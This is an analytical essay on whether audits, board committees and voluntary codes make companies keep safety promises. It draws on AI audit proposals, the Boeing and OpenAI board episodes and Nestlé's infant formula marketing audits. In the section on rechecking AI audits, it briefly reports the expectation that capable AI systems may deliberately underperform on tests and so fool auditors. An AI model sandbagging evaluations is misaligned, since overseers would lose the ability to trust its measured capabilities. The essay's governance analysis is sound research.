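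An embedded evaluator could notice things that a visitor with a fixed list of tests would miss, such as a safety team under pressure to approve a release. But people who spend months at a company also make friends there and may hope to be hired. The factory audits suggest that familiarity makes auditors slightly more lenient even when they visit only occasionally. The promise will be worth much more if the evaluators' employer decides whom to send and when to replace them, and the company can't stop them from publishing bad news.

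### Qualifications and independence

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it is now judging, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

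Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if the rules required them, but her objection is reasonable. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Apart from the review, these measures closely resemble those that had already failed in Gujarat, where auditors with the right degrees and certificates still falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. Qualifications keep out people who can't do the work, but a qualified auditor may still prefer to please the client.

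Brundage and colleagues go further in their proposal for AI audits, calling for standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, though they would let audits start before this is solved.

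They propose checking the auditors through an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of the audits. If those assessments included repeat tests of a random sample of findings, they would come close to the backchecks in Gujarat.

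Their proposal also grades audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At the next level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. So for now, even an honest auditor may have to repeat a company's false statement.

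Some of the people behind this proposal also have an interest in it. Its many contributors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. Miles Brundage himself worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' own association, is more cautious. It accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims "where appropriate", but holds that they don't replace a company's internal processes.

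### Could AI audits copy Gujarat?

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample, and any of them could measure a water sample. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar problem with accountants and suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time. The company still wouldn't choose its auditor, though the auditor might become too friendly with the company over those years.

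Backchecks could work for many factual claims. If an auditor reports that a model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, a second team could run similar requests on the same version and see whether it gets about the same result. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so the company would have to keep that version available. It would also have to trust a second group of outsiders with its secrets.

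Judgements are harder to recheck than measurements. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety staff have enough authority, so a difference between their reports wouldn't show that either had been dishonest. Backchecks also miss mistakes that both teams make. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems may be more likely to underperform on purpose in tests. A second team using the same tests could then reach the same wrong answer.

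Companies could still pool auditors' fees. The Accord's signatories could each pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, much as nuclear utilities pay INPO according to how many reactors they own. A body outside their control would choose the auditors and pay them from the fund, so the companies could no longer reward a lenient auditor. This would cost very little compared with training a model.

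### How to find out

Nobody knows how often AI audits pass false claims, because nobody has systematically rechecked them. The cheapest way to find out would be to have a second team recheck a random sample of findings from audits that companies bought in the usual way. The first Illinois audits in 2028 would be a good place to start. If the second team nearly always confirmed the findings, there would be much less reason to worry about companies paying their own auditors.

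If auditors hired by companies often didn't tell the truth, an experiment like the one in Gujarat could show whether different rules would help. Companies would hire their own auditors for some of their models and accept randomly assigned auditors, paid from a pool, for the rest. A second team would then recheck every factual claim in both groups of audits without knowing which group it came from.

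There are only a few frontier companies, but each audit contains many claims. Suppose company-hired auditors pass 29 per cent of claims falsely, as in Gujarat, and assigned ones pass 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.29 − 0.05)² ≈ 35 claims.

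The number of claims needed would be higher, because claims in the same audit tend to be right or wrong together. With ten claims per audit and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 130 claims, or 13 audits, per group. Five companies would provide enough audits if each had five or six models or major updates audited over two years. A smaller difference would take much longer to detect.

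The experiment would need the companies' consent, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. It would also need published results, including the names of auditors whose findings repeatedly failed the recheck, because otherwise an auditor would have little to gain from accuracy.

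## Whether giving the board responsibility changes conduct

An honest audit achieves little unless someone with authority acts on it, which in most companies means the directors. A board can dismiss the chief executive, decide what executives are paid and for what, and refuse to approve a product. Managers have no such power over their own boss. Philadelphia Electric's board used its power of dismissal when it pushed out the managers responsible for Peach Bottom.

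But most directors have other jobs and meet only every month or two, so they know mainly what managers tell them. They also usually owe their seats to shareholders, some of whom care about accidents only as far as accidents cost money.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, wrote guidance for offshore oil companies to address the lack of information. The CSB wants at least one director to have training in preventing major accidents, and one to raise the subject at every meeting and visit sites in person. It cites an industry report which found that boards discussed major accident prevention less often than almost any other topic. The federal offshore regulator had declined to issue such guidance because it didn't think it had the legal authority.

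### Do independent directors make workplaces safer?

An independent director doesn't work for the company and has no other important tie to it. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that independent directors hold more than half the seats on a listed company's board and all the seats on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Many companies already met the rule and others had to change, so researchers could compare the two groups.

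Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared injuries and illnesses from 1996 to 2008 at firms that had to change their boards under a rule and firms that did not. Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* reports that the sample covered 377 firms. The 88 that had to change their boards ran nearly 1,600 workplaces, and the rest ran more than 4,100. After the rule, injuries and illnesses at the 88 firms fell by 9 to 10 per cent of the sample average, relative to the other firms.

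Guo and Wang add in their summary, *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), that the chance of a workplace breaking federal safety rules fell by 17 per cent relative to the average. The firms that changed their boards also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets.

The two groups differed considerably at the start, which makes the result less certain. In 2000 and 2001 the firms that had to change had nearly 4.4 more cases per 100 full-time workers a year than the others. As with the chemical plants' emissions, an equal percentage fall in both groups could look like a benefit of the rule. For example, a 20 per cent fall in both would narrow the gap by 0.88 cases (0.2 × 4.4), or almost 10 per cent of the average, assuming an average of about 9. Comparing workplaces that started with similar injury rates would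 reduce this problem. The study was still a working paper when Safety+Health reported on it.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, reports the opposite. It also compares firms before and after the post-Enron reforms, using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as the event that changed boards. Injuries rose at firms that moved to independent boards, and firms whose boards gained an independent majority became less likely to include safety targets in executives' pay. This is weaker evidence than Guo and Wang's because the published abstract omits the sample size and the size of the increase.

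### How both results could be right

Independent directors may simply give shareholders more of what they want. Guo and Wang found that the safety gains were concentrated in firms where long-term investors with a record of favouring employees held above-median stakes. Other shareholders may care more about the next quarter's earnings. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found more injuries at companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts and traced them to heavier workloads and lower spending, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* The two studies of boards could both be correct if they drew on firms with different kinds of owners.

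Underreporting of injuries could also explain the conflict. A chief executive whose bonus depends on a low injury rate has a reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries. Recorded injuries could then fall where safety targets became more common and rise where they became rarer, even if the danger to workers did not change. Guo and Wang's finding on violations is evidence against this explanation because government inspectors record violations, but inspectors may visit less often when a firm reports few injuries.

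In Australia, large listed companies with more independent directors and safety-linked pay tend to have better safety outcomes, according to SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report*. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may adopt these practices and also be safer for other reasons. Researchers could learn more by repeating the two American studies on a single set of firms, sorted by who owned them before 2003.

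### The duty of oversight

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, the most popular state for American incorporation, have a legal duty to oversee what the company does. The duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, but shareholders who sued directors for breaching it rarely won. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court described the minimum a board must do.

The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that was linked to three deaths. Managers knew that tests had found the bacteria in some of the company's plants, but board minutes recorded no discussion of the results, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The court held that a board must at least try to set up a reasonable system to monitor such a risk.

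The directors replied that government inspectors already visited Blue Bell's plants regularly. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court rejected this argument because a company can comply with regulations while its board does nothing to monitor safety.

The ruling only let the case go ahead, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019) notes that the court still called the hurdle very high. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, and even gross negligence isn't enough. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people it harmed.

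Legal duties may still change behaviour if people fear being sued. In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that executives who aren't directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere, from 2006 to 2011. After the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 per cent relative to the others.

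The fall was larger where none of the executives responsible for managing risk, such as the chief legal officer, sat on the board. This makes sense, because executives who were also directors already had these duties before the ruling. The fall was also larger where these executives earned more relative to the chief executive, which Shen and colleagues treat as a sign of power. It was smaller at firms short of money. Making a particular executive answerable may therefore matter about as much as changing who sits on the board, at least for injuries that a firm can prevent fairly cheaply.

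### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders sue Boeing's directors. The shareholders alleged facts suggesting that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly and didn't require managers to report on it. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

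The settlement also changed the board. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and stopped letting one person be both chief executive and chair (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting.

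On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, slightly injuring eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and hadn't put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work.

Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the court dismissed the case. Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, found that the directors had received detailed reports on almost every major manufacturing risk and on what managers were doing about them. The court treated the reports as "yellow flags" at most. Directors who listen and respond in good faith aren't liable just because their response fails.

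That is probably a sensible rule for deciding who should pay damages, but it is little help in judging whether the committee made aircraft safer. The board was much better informed in 2023 than in 2018, but two of the problems reported to it weren't improving. One risk in the reports was that employees were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. Managers told the directors in 2023 that this problem had held "steady" since 2021 and that new training and other measures hadn't yet brought meaningful improvement. In June 2023 the committee also learned that the rate of rework, meaning repairs to earlier defects, had risen since 2022.

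Things might have been worse without the committee, since Boeing had lost many experienced workers in the pandemic. Managers also delayed some planned increases in production. After the accident, the committee met within a day and some of its members visited the factory, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went much further. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and before the end of the month it froze Boeing's planned expansion and effectively limited production to 38 of the aircraft a month. An FAA audit then found 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules.

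The 2026 ruling also matters for voluntary codes, because it separates business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to take, but they can't knowingly let the company break the law. If a company breaks a promise that no law requires it to keep, its directors can more easily defend the breach as a business decision. But once a state law requires the company to follow its own safety framework, an auditor's finding that it hasn't looks much more like a red flag that directors must not ignore.

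### What boards got wrong before ten disasters

Britain's nuclear regulator asked researchers at the Health and Safety Executive whether good corporate governance leads to good safety. Their literature search found only seven relevant papers, none of which answered the question. One surveyed directors of 15 companies owned by the city of Stockholm. Of these directors, 88 per cent thought it important to discuss goals and strategy, but only 30 per cent said they took part in such discussions.

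HSE's *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) examines ten cases, including the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Fukushima meltdown, the dam collapse at Brumadinho and the loss of two space shuttles, and describes eight recurring failures. Several concern bad news that either never left one part of the organisation or reached leaders who didn't want to hear it.

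The worst examples come from maternity care. An inquiry into hospitals in East Kent, England, examined 202 cases and found that the outcome could have been different in 97 of them if care had met national standards. Board members were "angry and hurt" at criticism and tried to discredit unwelcome results from staff surveys. The hospital trust also dismissed an employee who could have been a key witness to safety problems, apparently to silence them.

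Four of the ten cases involved NASA or Britain's National Health Service, which have no shareholders, so investor pressure can't fully explain why leaders ignore danger. Leaders also want to protect their reputations and meet their targets, and choosing directors who don't depend on investors won't change that.

HSE acknowledges that these cases can't show whether good governance prevents accidents, because the researchers looked only at organisations that had failed. If most organisations without disasters also had boards that disliked bad news, that trait wouldn't help predict accidents. The researchers suggest such failings may well be common, and outsiders rarely look for them until people have died.

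### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". On paper, the board had unusual freedom to overrule a chief executive. Its directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

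Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft then offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

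A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concern about the safety of a product, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. But it shows that a board with full legal authority over a chief executive can be unable to use it when staff can leave for a rival that is ready to employ them. A power company's board is less exposed to this problem because a reactor can't quickly move to another owner.

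The directors also made their task harder by giving the staff almost no evidence to justify what they had done. A better explanation might have won over some of the staff. But the directors themselves had less information than they needed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter.

### Committees, a trust and two founders

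OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Most of the committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company. It can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

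OpenAI's committee is in a stronger position than Boeing's, because it can stop a product directly and state officials have OpenAI's written commitments. But when OpenAI reorganised, almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board. Directors who spend one meeting on the company's growth may find it hard to put growth aside in the next. The committee also faces the same staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023.

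In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares, to change who chooses its directors. The trust's right to appoint directors grew in stages, and by 2026 it could choose a majority of the board. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. A director chosen by the trust can vote for a costly delay without worrying that investors will remove her.

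The trustees don't approve individual models, so their influence depends on which directors they appoint and what those directors learn from managers. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That may be a reasonable precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it leaves the final say with shareholders, who lose money when a model is delayed.

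At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 while owning only about 13 per cent of the company, because he holds shares with ten votes each. He can therefore decide who sits on the board. A committee can still collect information, question him and embarrass him by resigning, but if it tries to stop a product he wants, he can replace its members.

Elon Musk has similar control over xAI because SpaceX, in which he has held most of the votes, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. A 2025 law there lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the company before bringing suits like those against Boeing's directors, and few people could afford a stake that large in SpaceX.

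A founder's control of the company can also be an advantage. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no investor could remove him, while a chief executive without that control might lose the job. But whether the company keeps to its limit then depends on one person's judgement, and a board committee adds little when he disagrees.

### How to tell whether a committee has power

The White House Accord also calls for board committees, so outsiders will need a way to tell whether a committee has real power. The best evidence would be a record showing that managers proposed a release in writing, that the committee stopped or delayed it, and that the company complied even though it lost sales. It would also matter whether the committee's members were still serving a year later. A delay that the chief executive had already decided on or that a regulator had ordered wouldn't count.

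A committee with real power might seldom need to refuse anything, because managers would fix problems before asking for approval. Few refusals are also weak evidence in a young industry, where committees have made few decisions. If a committee had a one-in-ten chance of refusing each proposal, independently of its other decisions, it would still approve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Outsiders should therefore also look at what managers changed after the committee's questions, and whether those changes cost anything. Minutes written at the time would be more convincing than a company's later account.

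The committee's access to information is easier to check. It should be able to hire its own experts, and auditors and safety staff should be able to speak to its members without managers present. At Blue Bell, the test results never reached the directors. Boeing's directors did receive the reports, so access isn't enough, and a safety committee's minutes should also show what its members did when a problem they had known about for two years had not improved.

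## Whether limits last when they cost sales: infant formula

Infant formula is a harder test of voluntary limits than aircraft safety. A safer aircraft is usually easier to sell, but a salesperson who breaks a limit on promoting formula may sell more. Nestlé and Danone, two of the largest formula makers, accepted such a limit in about 150 countries. Their boards had to receive a yearly report on it, and auditors whom the companies hadn't chosen checked clinics and shops. If boards and auditors can protect a limit that reduces sales, some sign of it should appear here.

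### The marketing code and the share index

Formula can save a baby whose mother can't breastfeed. But a mother who stops breastfeeding may find it hard to start again, and formula mixed with dirty water can make a baby ill. In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a marketing code for formula. Under the code, companies shouldn't advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples or pay salespeople bonuses for selling more of it. It is a recommendation, so it has legal force only where a country writes it into law. Nestlé (2017) counted only 39 countries that had adopted all of it.

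FTSE4Good is a family of share indices, launched in 2001, for investors who want companies with good environmental and social records. At first it excluded every formula maker, because all faced allegations of breaking the code. According to FTSE Russell's *Providing Context to the FTSE4Good BMS Verification Process* (2015), the index provider then had no way to influence these makers of breast-milk substitutes (BMS). Its first special criteria, from 2004, admitted only Gerber, a baby-food maker that sold no formula. Gerber dropped out when Nestlé bought it.

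In September 2010 the FTSE4Good index adopted new criteria on company policies, lobbying, management systems, reporting and outside verification. TriplePundit's *FTSE4Good resets rules on breast milk substitutes* described them as making entry easier, with continued monitoring to compensate. Nestlé met them in March 2011. FTSE Group's *Providing Context to the 2012 Nestlé FTSE4Good BMS Verification* explains that Nestlé had to extend its policy of not promoting formula from some poorer countries to all 149 countries the index classed as higher-risk. Danone decided in June 2016 to follow the criteria and was in the index by June 2017. Reckitt, which had bought the formula maker Mead Johnson, met them in 2018.

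### What the index leaves out

| | WHO code and later resolutions | FTSE4Good criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | All | 149 higher-risk countries at first, 154 by 2021; elsewhere only local law |
| Milks | For children up to age three | For babies under 12 months |
| Management | Companies should monitor their own marketing | Also training, whistleblowing, a named executive and a yearly report to the board |

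FTSE Russell picked the higher-risk countries by their rates of child death and malnutrition. This was a sensible place to start, since formula does the most harm there. FTSE Russell hoped to apply the same standard everywhere later, but the 2021 assessments still treated higher-risk countries separately. At a workshop described in its *FTSE4Good BMS Marketing Criteria* (2015), some participants were already frustrated by the lack of progress in richer countries and on milks for children over 12 months. But Nestlé later said it would stop promoting formula for babies under six months in every country by the end of 2022.

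The age limit leaves a large gap because formula makers sell numbered "stages" under one brand, and a parent who sees an advert for the stage 3 milk may remember the brand when buying stage 1. In Thailand, auditors found that adverts for milks for children over 12 months carried logos associated with the same brands' infant formula, which did not break any of the index's rules.

Baby Milk Action (2014), a campaign group that supports a boycott of Nestlé, objects that the index tests companies against their own policies and not against the code. This matters less in higher-risk countries, where the index requires those policies to match the code for the products the index covers. Elsewhere, a company can pass by following local law, even if that law is weak. Danone has published a list of areas where its policy differs from the code.

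### How the auditors checked

FTSE invited three of the four largest accounting firms to bid for the work and chose PwC. A nutrition charity, GAIN, paid part of the cost of the first two rounds, and the Gates Foundation then took over. PwC therefore didn't depend on Nestlé for its fee, unlike most of the auditors described earlier.

For each round, a committee chose two higher-risk countries using a ranking that included child deaths, corruption, access to clean water and the state of local formula law. After the first round, it gave local law double weight and stopped considering how much Nestlé sold in a country, since head office might watch a small business less closely. Nestlé got about four weeks' notice of the countries in 2011, two to three weeks in 2012 and one week in later years.

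PwC worked through a list of 104 principles (103 by the last round). Its staff interviewed managers at head office and in each country, met distributors, and visited clinics and shops unannounced. In Malaysia and Angola, for example, they met 38 health workers, four distributors and the staff of 92 shops, according to PwC's *FTSE4Good Breast Milk Substitutes Marketing Criteria Assessment* (2014).

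Interviews are weak evidence of what salespeople do in a clinic. A nurse who remembers a free tin of formula from two years ago can rarely produce it, and PwC often asked for proof without getting any. If the salesperson and the nurse were both happy with a gift, neither has a reason to mention it. Local campaigners might have supplied some of the missing evidence, but several declined to meet PwC.

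One of the 104 principles concerned the board. In 2011 PwC found that Nestlé's yearly compliance reports hadn't reached its directors. By 2012 they had, so the audit corrected a basic failure. But Boeing's directors also received reports on problems that didn't improve, so Nestlé's board may have received the reports without putting pressure on anyone.

### Did the companies keep their own policy?

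The table lists some of what PwC reported about Nestlé. Health workers' claims in it are mostly unproven.

| Round | Countries | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | India, Zambia | Compliance reports hadn't reached the board; a shop sold formula from a Nestlé-branded cabinet |
| 2012 | Laos, Morocco | Two Moroccan health workers said Nestlé had left samples or that they felt able to ask for them |
| 2014 | Malaysia, Angola | Four of 20 Malaysian health workers recalled samples from two or more years earlier; one shop gave a 2 per cent discount |
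| 2016–17 | Nigeria, Thailand | Five of 170 health workers said Nestlé representatives had given free supplies |
| 2019–20 | Philippines | Health workers' accounts led to 23 findings; an online shop ran two discounts |

The most worrying claim came from Bangkok, where health workers at three of 13 private facilities said that every new mother got formula made by Wyeth, a Nestlé subsidiary, in her birth package. The facilities had bought the formula through a distributor, and PwC couldn't establish whether anyone had told them not to hand it out. Nestlé replied that it doesn't give free formula to new mothers or support hospitals in doing so.

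The audits did lead to changes. Nestlé wrote the marketing rules into its distributors' contracts and opened a public complaints line in 2014. That year PwC noticed that Nestlé's internal auditors hadn't interviewed health workers in Malaysia since 2012 or in Angola since 2011. By 2017 Nestlé had a standard method for such interviews.

Free samples, though, were reported in every round from 2012. About 3 per cent of the health workers in Nigeria and Thailand reported them. In the Philippines, 126 workers made five reports of being offered samples, so at most 4 per cent of them reported an offer. The two figures are too close, and the countries too different, to show whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

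The Philippine round was the most thorough. The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a Dutch non-profit, had taken over the work and hired Westat, an American research firm, to visit clinics and shops while PwC interviewed Nestlé. Nestlé had no warning of Westat's visits. The local team surveyed 43 health facilities in the Manila region, most of them chosen at random, and 43 shops. It also had data on six months of advertising on four television and 81 radio channels, and watched websites and social media for eight weeks.

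PwC's *Breast Milk Substitutes marketing criteria assessment* (2021) reports no breaches by Nestlé on television, radio, company websites, labels or shop shelves. Lazada, an online shop under contract with Nestlé, had cut the price of two formulas by 2 per cent. In clinics, however, health workers described offers of samples, leaflets for mothers, promotional materials, a coupon and a gift, though some of the samples may have been for children over 12 months.

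Nestlé may therefore have followed the limit most closely where the public could see whether it did. But Philippine law goes further than the WHO code, covers milks up to age three and allows a company's chairman to be imprisoned for up to a year. The law alone could explain the absence of adverts, even if the index had no effect.

Angola, which had no such law in 2014, is a better test of voluntary restraint. Out of 31 shops, PwC found one with formula in the window and one with a display at the end of an aisle. PwC does not mention in its summary that any of the 18 health workers it interviewed had received free samples. That is encouraging, but if 5 per cent of Angolan health workers had received samples, the chance of interviewing 18 who had not would still be about 40 per cent (0.95¹⁸).

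### Bonuses for market share

Nestlé's policy and the code both forbid bonuses that encourage higher sales of infant formula. But when PwC asked how Nestlé paid its staff, the company said it based bonuses on its share of the infant nutrition market.

A bonus for market share differs little from a bonus for sales volume. Suppose parents in a town buy 1,000 tins a month. To raise Nestlé's share from 35 to 36 per cent, the sales team has to sell ten more tins, just as it would for a volume bonus. The only difference is that a share bonus doesn't pay staff for getting more parents to use formula if rival brands grow just as fast.

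In the Philippines, staff who visited clinics earned rewards for high marks on tests of the marketing law, but other employees got no reward for keeping the rules. Salespeople there could, however, earn more by gaining market share. PwC noted that Nestlé's bonus policy hadn't changed since earlier rounds, so an incentive that worked against the limit remained in place after several audits.

Nestlé's internal records had a gap too. The Philippine office told PwC that when its own monitoring found what looked like a one-off breach, it entered the breach in the company's central database only if the breach recurred. A yearly board report based on that database would leave out breaches that didn't recur.

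### Did parents see less marketing?

A company can follow its own marketing policy without reducing the marketing parents see, if the policy leaves out enough products and countries. ATNI measures companies against the WHO code rather than their own policies. Danone's score rose from 46 per cent in 2018 to 68 per cent in 2021, when it ranked first and Nestlé second, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* (2021). ATNI's *BMS Index Executive Summary 2024* (2024) reports that both companies scored between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024.

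ATNI studied different countries for each index, so neither the earlier rise in scores nor the later fall shows whether marketing got better or worse. The 2018 scores drew on Nigeria and Thailand, and the 2021 scores on the Philippines and Mexico. ATNI's *BMS and CF Marketing Indexes 2024* (2024) drew on China, Germany, Indonesia, Viet Nam and the United States. A company that does nothing beyond local law in rich countries will score badly once ATNI assesses its marketing there. ATNI also measured some improvements in policies and practices after 2021, despite the lower scores.

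The 2024 scores for marketing on the ground are still very low. Danone got 8.3 per cent across four countries (ATNI's *Danone Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024)) and Nestlé 6.6 per cent across five (ATNI's *Nestlé Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024)). Rich countries can't explain all of this. If ATNI gave Nestlé's five countries equal weight and Nestlé scored zero in Germany and the United States, its average in China, Indonesia and Viet Nam could be at most

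6.6 × 5 / 3 = 11 per cent.

Milks for older children, which the code covers and the index doesn't, may account for part of the rest.

Membership of the share index was also a poor guide to a company's marketing by 2024. Reckitt, which had met the index's criteria six years earlier, scored below 10 per cent. The top score, 37 per cent, went to FrieslandCampina, a farmer-owned Dutch dairy company that couldn't have joined the index because it has no listed shares.

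Food makers object to these scores. They told NutraIngredients (*Danone, Nestlé, Kraft Heinz baby food 'unfit for promotion'*, 2024) that they obey local laws, sometimes do more, and shouldn't be judged by guidance. A low score doesn't mean a company broke the law, but under the code, companies should follow its principles whether or not a government has made them law. Nestlé has also cited the code in its own defence. In 2014 its chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathé, told the Guardian that FTSE4Good's audits required Nestlé to prove that it complied with the WHO code. According to Baby Milk Action, FTSE had to ask Nestlé more than once to stop suggesting this.

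Surveys of parents come closest to measuring what the code is meant to prevent. A study published by WHO and UNICEF in 2022 surveyed about 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries. Just over half said that formula companies had targeted them with marketing. Among women in the cities studied, 84 per cent in Britain, 92 per cent in Viet Nam and 97 per cent in China had seen or heard such marketing. Formula marketing was therefore still reaching most parents in those places despite Nestlé's and Danone's promises. The study can't show whether either promise reduced it, because it covered the whole industry and there is no earlier survey to compare it with.

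Much of that marketing has moved online. Digital platforms accounted for 61 per cent of the breaches ATNI counted in 2024. A second WHO report in 2022 covered 264 formula brands' social media accounts, which posted about 90 times a day and reached 229 million users. The auditors of the early FTSE4Good rounds spent most of their time in clinics and shops, where they would have seen very little of the online marketing. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a resolution urging governments to regulate digital marketing of formula.

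### What a company risks by failing

FTSE's original rule was to delete a company if an audit found significant breaches and the company hadn't dealt with them by the next audit. FTSE Russell's *2021 Update on BMS Verification Data Used for the FTSE4Good Index Series* (2021) says only that breaches over several rounds could lead to deletion. In the early rounds, the committee judged that Nestlé was meeting the criteria "on balance", which leaves a lot of room for individual breaches.

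FTSE carried out the threat in September 2011, when it deleted Pfizer. Pfizer had bought Wyeth and failed to bring its formula business up to the standard in the time allowed. FTSE has deleted more than 400 companies for failing at least one of its criteria.

The direct financial penalty for deletion is small, though. In June 2025 funds that tracked or compared themselves with FTSE4Good indices held about $15.6 billion, according to FTSE Russell's *FTSE4Good 25th anniversary report*. If a company made up 1 per cent of those holdings, deletion might lead the funds to sell $156 million of its shares, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the shares of a company worth $200 billion. Other investors would buy them.

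A place in the index raises S in the condition L < p × S + R, because the company then has a good reputation to lose. But it can also reduce the penalty from campaigners. The United Reformed Church in Britain, which had boycotted Nestlé products, agreed in 2010 to stop if the company got into the index, and it ended the boycott after Nestlé joined. Baby Milk Action complains that the index loosened its criteria between the church's decision and Nestlé's admission, so the church's members had voted on a tougher test than the one Nestlé passed. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger.

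The index still runs, but FTSE Russell has withdrawn from the detailed work on formula. In 2019 it decided to stop organising its own audits and rely on ATNI's, because the two organisations were doing much the same work. In 2021 it merged its special formula committee into a general one and said it would publish the audit reports for the last time. It now selects companies by an overall score across 14 themes, and gives a company that falls below the minimum 12 months to improve before removing it. Formula marketing is only a small part of that score for a company with as wide a range of business as Nestlé.

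### Did keeping the limit cost sales?

None of the audits or indices measured how the limit affected sales, so nobody can say whether Nestlé and Danone gave up a lot of money or very little.

Rival formula makers behaved as if meeting FTSE's criteria would lose them a lot of sales. Some told FTSE that the criteria were unrealistic because they restricted marketing, and stayed out. When Nestlé welcomed Danone's decision to adopt the criteria, it called accepting limits beyond the law "a courageous step, particularly in a challenging economic and business context". Both the rivals and Nestlé had reason to exaggerate the likely losses, the rivals to excuse staying out and Nestlé because it had adopted the criteria earlier.

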